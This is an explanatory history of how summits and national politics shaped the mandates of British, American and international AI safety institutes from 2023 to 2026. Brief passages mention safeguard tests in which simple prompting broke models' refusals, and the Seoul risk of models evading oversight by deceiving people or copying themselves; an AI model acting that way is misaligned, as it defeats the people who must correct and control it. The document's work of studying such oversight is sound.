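# How summits and national politics shaped the mandates of AI safety institutes, 2023 to 2026

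## What an AI safety institute does and who sets its mandate

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without any power to regulate them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Other governments followed, and in November 2024 nine countries and the European Commission formed an international network of such bodies (the Network). Britain changed government in July 2024 and the United States in January 2025. The British institute, its American counterpart and the Network have all since dropped the word "safety" from their names. Whether their work also changed is harder to determine, and depends on what they do and who decides it.

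### Regulators, standards bodies and private evaluators

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes. It found that all three had technical staff working inside government on the safety of advanced AI, and that none had regulatory powers.

A regulator can order a company to do something or fine it for refusing. Britain decided at the start that its institute would not have these powers. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told Parliament that the new body was "not a regulator" and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. The European Union's AI Office is an exception. It evaluates models and belongs to the Network, but it also enforces the EU's AI Act, as the think tank CFG points out in *The AI Safety Institute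 Network*.

The line between an institute and a standards body is less clear. A standards body writes down agreed ways of building or measuring things and leaves others to apply them, whereas an institute tests particular models. The US center does some of both. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and helps companies develop voluntary standards. Araujo and colleagues report that some analysts complain of duplication here.

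Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research run much the same kinds of test, and the UK institute used demonstrations from both at Bletchley, but they lack access to state secrets. The department argued in 2023 that only governments can evaluate national security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. Araujo and colleagues think government standing probably also helped the institutes negotiate access, since a company that refuses a voluntary request may later face a compulsory one. They also report the worry that closeness to industry could compromise an institute's impartiality. That worry is hard to dismiss when an institute needs permission from the company it is testing.

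### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. In late 2024 the US and UK institutes, then both called AI Safety Institutes, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model and published an unusually full account (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

The process starts with an access agreement, which is voluntary in both countries. The UK institute cannot test every model. In its early days, the AI Safety Institute (2024) chose models based on the computing power used to train them and how widely the developer was likely to make them available. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's staff asked for a version of the model without its trained refusals, the ability to switch other safeguards off, and a way to train the model further. They also asked for technical discussions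 with the company's own evaluators and guarantees that the company would not log the tests, since a developer with a record of the tests can prepare its next model for them.

Next, staff choose a risk area. The UK institute's list at that time covered misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), autonomous systems, safeguards, and societal impacts, which are AI's wider effects on people, such as manipulating their beliefs. For each area, staff try to trace how a capability could lead to harm, such as how coding skill could enable an attack on critical infrastructure. Without such a path, it is unclear what a test score implies about risk. For o1, the two institutes chose biology, cyber, and software and AI development.

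Institutes then need tasks to test the model on. Question sets take the fewest resources, because a second AI model can mark the answers against a rubric written by experts. Agent tasks come next. In these, the model gets software tools and works through many steps towards a goal. Experts can also probe the model by hand, which is called red teaming. The studies that take the most resources measure whether people do a task better with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. The UK institute planned to start with a few days of automated tests and move to studies lasting several weeks only if the early results looked worrying. In the cyber part of the o1 test, the US institute used 40 public "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them privately developed.

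A model can fail such a task for minor technical reasons, so testers work to draw out its best performance. The early version of o1 had trouble with tool commands and output formats. Staff ran it on a practice set, used the results to adjust the prompts and surrounding software, and ran the full tests. They then went back to the practice set to fix the remaining problems and ran everything again. Keeping practice tasks separate from test tasks guards against scores inflated by tuning on the test tasks.

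o1 solved 45% of the American puzzles at least once in ten attempts, ahead of the best comparison model at 35%. On the British tasks pitched at a "technical non-expert", it scored 79%, behind the best comparison model at 90%. The samples are small. By the formula in the joint report, a 45% score over 40 tasks has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so a ten-point lead is weak evidence by itself. The institutes added that real users, with more time, would probably find ways to get more out of the model, so these scores are more likely to understate its abilities than overstate them.

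Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to make the released product do what its developer trained it to refuse. Before the Bletchley summit, the UK institute worked on this with the company Faculty AI. Basic prompting immediately broke the safeguards of the models they tried, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. The joint o1 exercise measured only capabilities, on a version that lacked the full protections planned for release.

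The two institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before o1 came out. An evaluation can most easily change something at this stage, because the company can still strengthen a safeguard or delay the release, though the institutes can't require it to do either. They also declined to certify the model, warning that their results did not indicate whether it was safe or fit for release.

The last step is deciding whether to publish the results. The two governments published their o1 results, while OpenAI mentioned the tests in its safety document for the model but left out the findings. The AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that it would publish only a selection of its results and withhold proprietary and security-sensitive material. It also kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game them. There are decent reasons for this secrecy, but an outsider who finds no report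 on a model can't tell whether the institute found nothing, found something it could not publish, or never got access.

### The six features of a mandate

A mandate is what a body is asked and able to do. Six features describe it:

1. Stated scope: the risks and systems that official documents assign to the body.
2. Legal powers: what it can compel a company to do, if anything.
3. Access to models: which ones it can test, how deeply, and whether before public release (pre-deployment access).
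4. Money and staff.
5. Reporting line: the minister or office to which it answers.
6. Publication: what it may make public, and who can stop it.

A hypothetical country has an Institute for AI Safety with forty staff and agreements with three developers. It reports to the science minister and publishes a summary of every test. A new government renames it the Centre for AI Resilience, but its staff, budget, agreements, responsible minister, task list and published summaries stay the same, so its mandate has not changed. Two years later, the science minister decides that test results may go only to ministers, which removes the public's only view of the institute's work. That decision changes the mandate, even though the name stays the same and no newspaper reports it.

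In practice, several things about an institute can change at once. When the US center took its second name, NIST (2025) described it as industry's main contact in government for testing and research on "commercial AI systems". After the center took its third name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* kept that description but replaced "AI" with "SI". The substitution matches a September 2026 order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The description shows no change in the center's role, but around the same time officials there were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In Britain, the AI Security Institute's own website presents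 it as a directorate of the science department, while the government's central website lists it under the same name as part of the Cabinet Office.

The government of the day mostly sets these features. The UK institute has no basis in legislation, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, so ministers can change its scope without a vote in Parliament. In the United States, the commerce secretary announced the 2025 overhaul at the president's direction. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to put the US center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Funding depends on budgets as well as ministers' wishes, and the US center has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Governments have the least control over access, because developers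 must consent to it where the agreements are voluntary.

### What a summit declaration can and cannot do

A summit declaration is politically but not legally binding on the governments that agree to it, so a minister who ignores it risks little more than embarrassment.

A summit can still set an agenda. At Bletchley, a group of governments and leading companies backed joint work on testing the next generation of models, and the following spring the AI Security Institute reported "real engagement" from the companies on tests before release. That sequence does not prove that the summit caused the engagement. An upcoming summit also gives ministers and officials a deadline for having something to present. CFG saw the February 2025 Paris summit as a common deadline for the institutes to work out risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer should have to act.

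Third, a declaration supplies wording for later documents. At Seoul in May 2024, more than twenty countries affirmed the role of safety institutes in international cooperation (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*). Six months later, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) based its mission statement on the Seoul text. CSIS observed in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* that the Seoul statement defined no specific goals or mechanisms for the collaboration. The Network's members also worded their commitments cautiously, promising to work "in line with our mandates" and attaching "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" to each of their four areas of work.

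An institute's legal powers and budget have to come from its own government or legislature, because a summit declaration cannot create them. The EU AI Office can enforce rules because European legislators passed the AI Act. In April 2023, Britain announced the first £100 million for the taskforce that became the UK institute, about half a year before countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. A summit may still make it easier for a minister to ask for money or a law.

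### Three readings of a rename

One reading is that the American institute changed only its name in June 2025. Before the change, Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) that a draft announcement left the body's responsibilities largely the same. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, relayed the view that the core mission continued under a new name. If so, all six features should be the same before and after the renaming.

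Another view is that the scope narrowed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes a shift in Britain from broad AI safety to narrower national security concerns. But in a written statement to the UK Parliament on the Security Institute, the government still named risks "from the models themselves". That phrase covers loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily correct or stop it. If the institute's scope really narrowed, some topics should disappear from its tests and published work.

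The new name may also have protected the work. A politician who sees "safety" as code for regulation may close an institute with that word in its name but leave the same staff alone under a different name. This explanation is the hardest to check because it depends on what would have happened without the rename. An unchanged testing programme is equally consistent with a protective rename and a cosmetic one, so distinguishing them requires evidence of motives or of how close the institute came to losing its staff and funding.

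### Summits and renames, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park |
| November 2023 | Britain launches its AI Safety Institute; the United States announces its own |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit |
| 21 November 2024 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes launches in San Francisco |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris |
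| 14 February 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| 3 June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| December 2025 | The Network becomes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi |
| By 12 October 2026 | CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

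## Britain's taskforce and the Bletchley summit, 2023

The UK institute began as a plan to help Britain build and use AI. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set aside £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large general-purpose systems such as those behind ChatGPT. In the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers linked the money to economic growth, better public services and "sovereign" national capability. They planned to spend it on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. They mentioned safety often, but mainly as a way to get businesses and the public to trust AI enough to adopt it. By November the same body was testing models for dangerous capabilities, and ministers had taken away the rest of its work.

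### From building AI to testing it

The taskforce turned towards safety in June, when ministers picked the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research a key focus for the months before an international summit that autumn. Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and agreed to sell any personal holdings in companies that build foundation models.

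On 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, "frontier" meaning the most capable systems of the day. A written statement to Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), said the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating systems that could threaten public safety and global security. The taskforce's work had changed before this first rename, as Hogarth had already spent 11 weeks hiring safety researchers.

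In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) measured that hiring in years of combined experience with frontier AI. When Hogarth arrived in June, the science department had employed one frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience. By September the total was over 50 years. That total doesn't show how many researchers there were, because five people with ten years each count the same as 25 people with two. By February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, according to *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024).

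National security officials held three of the first seven seats on the taskforce's advisory board, including one for the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano also had seats. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came from Sunak's private office. But the taskforce was formally part of the science department. The department's top civil servant answered for the taskforce's spending, and its ministers answered to Parliament.

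The two older jobs, finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British AI capability, remained part of the taskforce's remit through the summer, and the September statement still listed both. In November the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which took over only the safety research and evaluations. The department kept the other two jobs as ordinary policy work. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, written after this change, describes a body whose purpose had always been to evaluate, discuss and mitigate AI risks. That description fits the taskforce from June onwards but not the April plan.

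The new institute kept Hogarth as chair. Emran Mian, a senior official in the department, told MPs that the £100 million covered two financial years. The department promised to repeat the 2024–25 amount every year until the end of the decade if the institute could show it still needed the money.

### Sunak's reasons

Sunak announced the summit on a trip to the United States. The following week, in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) on 12 June, he argued that Britain had to act quickly to remain one of the world's technology capitals. According to The Independent's *Sunak to pitch UK as ‘geographical home’ of AI regulation*, he also wanted Britain to become the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation and was positioning it as a possible host for a global regulator.

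By October, Britain's pitch no longer included the regulator. At the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak warned that mistakes with AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023). In the same speech, he announced the institute, said there would be no rush to regulate and told people not to lose sleep over AI, BusinessCloud reported. The documented motives therefore included commercial and diplomatic aims and a stated fear of catastrophic misuse.

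Some evidence suggests that the fear was sincere. In May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he surprised them by turning a polite discussion of economic opportunity to the risks, and got each of them to agree to let the taskforce test models before release. He raised the subject in private and before he had announced a summit, which counts against the idea that he only wanted publicity. However, the account relies on two unnamed people and was published 20 months after the meeting.

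The other suggested motives are commentators' inferences. TelecomTV's *UK prime minister Sunak stakes claim to AI fame* described Sunak as seeming increasingly desperate for good news. This is a reporter's impression, though a plausible one of a leader who went on to lose the next election by a landslide.

A more substantial inference is that the institute took the place of a law. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* noted that Britain and several other countries had chosen to set up safety institutes instead of binding rules on advanced AI. GovAI's *From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts that by 2022 Britain had settled on a "pro-innovation" policy in which existing regulators took a light touch. An institute without powers fitted that policy well. When an MP asked why the government had not proposed an AI bill in autumn 2023, Mian replied that ministers had seen no evidence that existing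 regulators lacked the powers they needed. The reply shows that the government did not want a bill that year, but not that ministers created the institute to avoid one.

### The text of the Bletchley Declaration

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the declaration at the summit on 1 and 2 November. New Zealand joined a year later. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, considered getting both the United States and China to agree one of the summit's main achievements. He also told MPs that the wish to include China was one reason the text stayed "relatively high-level".

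*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) sorts the risks into two groups. The first comes from AI already used in daily life, including in housing, employment, health and justice. The declaration lists many issues that need to be addressed in these areas, among them human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, and the signatories welcomed the efforts of existing international forums to deal with them. The second group comes from frontier AI and consists of deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do not do what people want. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and they accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

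The Bletchley Declaration defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models", along with narrow systems that could cause comparable harm. According to Clifford, the definition had been contentious before the summit. It contains no measurable threshold, such as an amount of computing power. Taken literally, it also sets the bar at the capabilities of November 2023, so it would cover more and more ordinary models as the technology improved. The definition was adequate for a statement of shared concern, but an institute would need its own criterion for choosing which models to test.

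The signatories said developers of frontier AI had a "particularly strong responsibility" to ensure safety, including through evaluations, and encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure dangerous capabilities. Governments were to build "relevant public sector capability" and tools for safety testing. The text contains no promise to test models before release and no mention of safety institutes.

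Each country also kept a good deal of discretion, and the text did not require any of them to set up a testing body. Governments would classify risks "where appropriate" according to their national circumstances and laws. They would write their own policies, "recognising our approaches may differ", and consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, wording close to the British government's own.

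### The institute's founding paper

Britain had decided on its institute before the summit opened, and the institute's founding paper went further than the summit's declaration. The department gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, carrying out basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. The third function was partly a response to competition law and trade secrecy, which limit what AI companies can tell each other. The department thought the institute could act as a trusted go-between.

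The paper also set out four areas for early evaluations, which overlap only partly with the declaration.

| Concern | Bletchley Declaration | Founding paper |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Deliberate misuse, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Help with cybercrime, biology, chemistry, persuasion, disinformation and acquiring weapons |
| Control | Unintended problems of control | Deceiving operators, self-replication, adapting to human attempts to intervene |
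| Society | Bias, fairness and privacy, with a welcome for work in existing forums | Bias, discrimination, privacy, psychological effects, manipulation, effects on democracy |
| Safeguards | Safety testing in general | Attacks on a system's protections, and research into better ones |

The third row matters most for later arguments about scope, because it shows that Britain chose a wider scope than the summit text required. The declaration places bias and privacy among the general problems of AI, not in the frontier agenda, but the department included them in the institute's own tests, before and after release.

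The department also defined AI safety broadly, as understanding and preventing any harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, including psychological, social and economic harm. It defined AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attack, theft or tampering. Both were within the institute's scope. Under these definitions, a terrorist using a chatbot to plan a biological attack was a safety problem, not a security problem.

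The department said the institute would neither be a regulator nor determine government regulation. The institute's findings would inform ministers and existing regulators, who would decide what to do. This role was much more limited than that of the global regulator Sunak had floated in June.

One of the institute's tasks did come from the summit, where the countries present agreed to produce an international report on the state of the science, with Bengio as chair. The institute supplied the staff to support the report. This gave the national institute an ongoing international role that did not depend on access to anyone's models.

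### Distant risks and present harms

In Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, experts complained that the government was focusing too much on catastrophic but speculative risks and too little on harms AI was already causing. If they were right, the institute would inherit that bias, because the taskforce's researchers had prepared the demonstrations that opened the summit's discussions.

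Clifford and Mian answered the charge six days after the summit, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Clifford rejected the division of risks into long-term and short-term, because he expected much more powerful models within a year. He also pointed out that the agenda had included bias, election interference and misinformation. In one of the institute's demonstrations, a model gave less ambitious advice when the user's wording suggested a working-class background. Mian said that press reports had "massively oversold" the split between groups worried about present harms and those worried about extinction, and that civil society organizations of both kinds had attended.

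This answers the claim that the organizers ignored present harms, but not the claim that they gave them less weight. Clifford said that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk, and that governments still disagreed about whether bias and unequal economic effects counted as safety issues. When the committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked what the government was doing about algorithms that screen tenants, Mian replied that existing regulators would deal with harms in their own sectors. So the government put its new money and technical staff into frontier risks and relied mostly on existing powers for everything else.

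The institute's early record is also mixed. In October 2023 the taskforce hired Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in evaluating social harms (techUK, 2024). Four months later Hogarth announced that Chowdhury and the institute would find "other ways of collaborating", and that Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist, would lead its work on societal impacts. Hogarth's published list of tests still included societal impacts, but described them as how people are affected by interacting with AI and what they use it for. It no longer mentioned discrimination or democracy. The change suggests that the institute's emphasis was shifting a year before it changed its name, though a few lines in a progress report can't prove that staff had dropped those subjects.

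### The testing pledge and what companies did

The agreement on testing came from a separate meeting on the summit's second day. Ten countries, the EU and nine companies took part. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The organizers did not invite China to this session. Clifford denied any disagreement. He said that such intrusive testing called for countries with shared values and long-standing security ties, and that Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets anyway.

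A week later, the government told Parliament that it had secured "Government-led testing pre-deployment" and called this a game changer, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). The document itself, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is weaker, since it is a statement by the chair of the meeting and not a signed agreement. Participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models, and acknowledged that somebody should assess the risks before and after release, but no company undertook to hand over a particular model by a particular date. When an MP pressed Clifford on this, he agreed that the deal was not binding and that in theory the companies could "walk away from it tomorrow".

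The wording was also weak for Britain because governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations took place for models "developed within their countries", and most of the nine companies were American. The statement gave Britain little claim to test a company's models without that company's agreement, except in the case of Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

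Britain had already learned that its access to models depended on the companies' consent. In June Sunak had announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" to their models. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) observed that it was still unclear what they would share. According to TIME, officials then asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run or copy it. The companies considered this out of the question. Officials realized they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, withdrew the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

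The two sides settled on tests run on the companies' own computers. The companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. The testers agreed not to type in classified information and used harmless stand-ins instead. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to give detailed laboratory advice about a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

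Clifford told MPs that Britain was "not asking at this stage" for weights because testers needed only the kind of access that the public would have. He said governments should test the chatbot if that was what a company planned to offer, and needed the whole model only if the company planned to publish it. This is a sensible principle for studying misuse, but his account leaves out the companies' refusal, and studying a model's weights for hidden dangers would take deeper access than the public gets.

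Hogarth reported in February 2024 that testing before release had begun. That month Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were complaining of delay and pressing the institute to say how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found risks, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. The second question was fair, since nothing in the Bletchley statement set out what a developer had to do about a bad result.

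In May, the Commons science committee was concerned by "suggestions" that some developers had not given the institute access to test their models before release, WiredGov reported. Clark called on the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models, according to Professional Security's *MPs on AI*. The committee did not present the suggestions as a finding, and outsiders could not check them without a public list of requests and refusals.

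Hersey (2024) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that the institute had tested 16 models by the end of its first year. TIME named three that the institute had examined before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. All three came from the companies that had promised access in June 2023, five months before Bletchley. The institute did not publish everything, so it may have examined others before launch. Still, the known record suggests that the summit did more to publicize the earlier deal than to extend it to the other six companies.

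### Washington's institute

The United States founded its own institute in the same week, after President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October, two days before the summit. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report to the federal government on their training and safety tests, and it directed NIST to write guidelines for testing. Britain had no such reporting requirement. But a later president can revoke an executive order, and Donald Trump revoked this one in January 2025.

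Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute in London on 1 November, the first day of the summit. It would belong to the Commerce Department, which placed it inside NIST. Clark told his committee that the American institute would issue technical guidance to regulators on issues including labelling AI-generated content, harmful algorithmic discrimination and transparency. He asked whether the British institute would do the same. Mian said it was too early to say definitively.

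Clark concluded that Britain had fallen behind. He had a point on present harms, because the Americans had given their institute a role in addressing discrimination by algorithms already in use, while Britain left that to individual regulators. But he overstated the case when he described NIST's guidance as "directions", because it does not bind regulators or companies. NIST's new institute had a broader remit than the British one but no more power over developers.

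CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* counts the British and American institutes among the summit's major tangible outcomes. This is only partly true of Britain's, since the taskforce was already doing the work and Sunak had announced its successor a week before the summit. The claim is stronger for the American institute, which Harris announced in Britain on the summit's opening day, though Washington might have acted anyway. Britain's body was also further along. It had researchers and early results to present at Bletchley, while a week after Harris's speech Mian was still referring to "the safety institution that they may create".

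## The Seoul summit and the spread of institutes, 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second AI summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, with a video conference for leaders on the first day and a meeting of ministers in Seoul on the second. By then, Japan and Singapore had set up institutes, and Canada had promised money for one. The hosts added innovation and inclusivity to an agenda that had been mostly about safety at Bletchley. But at Seoul, governments wrote the institutes into a summit text for the first time and agreed to connect them.

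### Why the hosts widened the agenda

Korean officials were open about the change. Song Sang-hoon, a director general at the science ministry, wanted to go "beyond AI safety alone", according to The Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*. Wang Yun-jong, a deputy national security adviser, said participants would also discuss AI's "positive aspects", according to Daum's *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week*.

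President Yoon Suk Yeol had been calling for global digital rules since before Bletchley. In September 2023 his government issued a "Digital Bill of Rights" with five principles: freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. The summit's three themes look like a shorter version of that list. In his opening speech, published by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), he called innovation a new engine of growth and argued that everyone should benefit from AI, wherever they live and whatever they earn.

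Yoon also had domestic reasons. He wanted South Korea to become one of the top three AI powers, after the United States and China, and the country's draft AI Basic Law had failed to pass before the summit, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. A country trying to catch up has little to gain from a summit that treats the leading models mainly as a danger, but it does benefit from common rules if it hopes to sell abroad. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opening Remarks* to an industry forum held alongside the summit warned that a patchwork of national regulations makes compliance harder for companies.

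Britain had less reason to want a change, but it could easily accept the wider agenda because Sunak had presented safety and growth as complementary from the start. In a joint newspaper article, he and Yoon wrote that "significant gaps" remained in AI governance and that the summit would address them while promoting all three priorities (The Korea Times, 2024).

CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* saw some merit in the complaint that the extra topics diluted what had made Bletchley unusual. The ministers' text only partly supports that complaint. Safety shared the agenda with innovation, which got four paragraphs, and inclusivity, which got three, but the commitments on safety did not get weaker. The six paragraphs on safety are more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

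### What governments agreed about the institutes

Ten countries and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). In its fourth paragraph, the leaders supported efforts to "create or expand" safety institutes, research programmes and other relevant institutions, "including supervisory bodies". This list was broad enough that the EU's AI Office, which enforces a law, could take part as a supervisory body, and a country could join without founding an institute.

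The leaders attached an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which discusses the institutes at more length. They wanted "complementarity and interoperability" in technical methods, meaning that one institute's tests should fit with another's. They said their steps "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring harms and incidents, exchanging or jointly creating evaluations, and setting up shared technical resources. They ended with a "shared ambition" to develop an international network.

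The British government described this more firmly on the day. Its press release, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, says the agreement "committed nations" to work towards launching the network, and that the cooperation "will include" sharing information about models. The leaders had written "may" and added "as appropriate". Ministers had also oversold the Bletchley testing statement when they described it to Parliament six months earlier, so the press releases are a poor guide to what governments had promised.

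The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU adopted a separate statement. The organizers had again invited China only to the ministers' meeting, and China did not sign the statement.

In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024), ministers named two kinds of severe risk. A model might meaningfully help non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The Bletchley signatories had named misuse, biotechnology and problems of control only in general terms, so the Seoul statement gave testers a clearer idea of what to look for.

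They also planned to share evaluation datasets through their institutes and to work together on guidelines for safety testing. They would try to identify, with companies and researchers, the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. As at Bletchley, they accepted a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of models developed "in our jurisdictions", which again favoured the United States over the United Kingdom.

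### What the companies signed

Sixteen companies agreed to the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the AGORA policy archive. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company would judge for itself whether a model's risks were below its thresholds, and would not develop or deploy the model if it could not reduce them enough.

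The text never mentions safety institutes, but it gives a role to "home governments", those of the countries where the companies have their headquarters. Companies would take input from them on thresholds "as appropriate", consider the results of the governments' evaluations, and share with them, or with a body they appoint, details too sensitive to publish. Nine of the sixteen companies were American. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates had two each, and Canada, China and France had one each. Britain had co-hosted the summit and ran the best-equipped institute, but it was not the home government of any company on the list, because Google DeepMind belongs to an American parent.

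The companies had promised to assess risks during training where appropriate, but not to give governments any specific information at that stage. An institute that first learns of a model when it is finished has much less time to test it. Belfield (2025) addressed this gap in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*

The promise to publish frameworks had some effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later found capability thresholds in the policies of nine companies, eight of which were among the original sixteen signatories. Cohere, another signatory, put more weight on risks in particular fields of use. Anthropic and a few others had begun such policies before Seoul, so the summit spread an existing practice.

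### The case against voluntary access

Four days before the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that the British model, which other countries were copying, was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe. Its researchers had spoken to dozens of people working on evaluations and on safety in industries such as pharmaceuticals.

Part of their case was that a developer can train a model on the test questions or choose tests on which it does well. A small change after testing can also alter a model's behaviour, so the version an institute examines may behave differently from the one the public gets. A model's safety also depends on where people use it, so tests of GPT-4 reveal little about a medical or legal product that another company builds on it.

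The researchers also wrote, citing press reports, that three of the four major developers had not given the UK institute the access it had requested before releasing their latest models. Where the institute did get access, it could usually only send prompts to the model and could not inspect the training data. The researchers compared the arrangement to testing a new drug by standards the drug company had set, with no regulator able to refuse approval. They wanted Parliament to give the institute and existing regulators powers to compel access and to stop the release of unsafe products.

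According to the AI Safety Newsletter, which summarized Politico's reporting, Google DeepMind had given the institute early access, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The companies gave practical reasons for resisting. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then at Meta, objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in every country and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

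Araujo and colleagues noted that the UK institute denied the reports. Access also improved soon afterwards. Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June, and in August both Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the US institute. This is evidence against the claim that voluntary access was collapsing, but it does not address the objection that companies could decide when to grant it.

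*The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by All Tech Is Human, points out that the institute never promised to declare any system "safe". That is a fair defence of the institute's staff but a weaker one of ministers. Sunak welcomed the network at Seoul by saying that "we must ensure it's safe", which invited the public to expect more than the tests could deliver.

Araujo and colleagues defended the institutes' lack of legal powers. They thought it kept the institutes small, technical and out of political fights, and left regulation to agencies built for it. They conceded that an agency with both technical staff and legal powers might write better rules.

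The Ada Lovelace Institute's argument for compulsory access is stronger than its argument for a power to block releases. A law could require developers to give testers the models and training data they need. Blocking a release requires a standard for how dangerous is too dangerous, and the ministers at Seoul had only just agreed to look for one, whereas drug regulators already have agreed measures of whether a medicine works. Compulsion also would not stop a developer from training on a public test. The proposal would be expensive, since the researchers estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, roughly twice the UK institute's annual budget.

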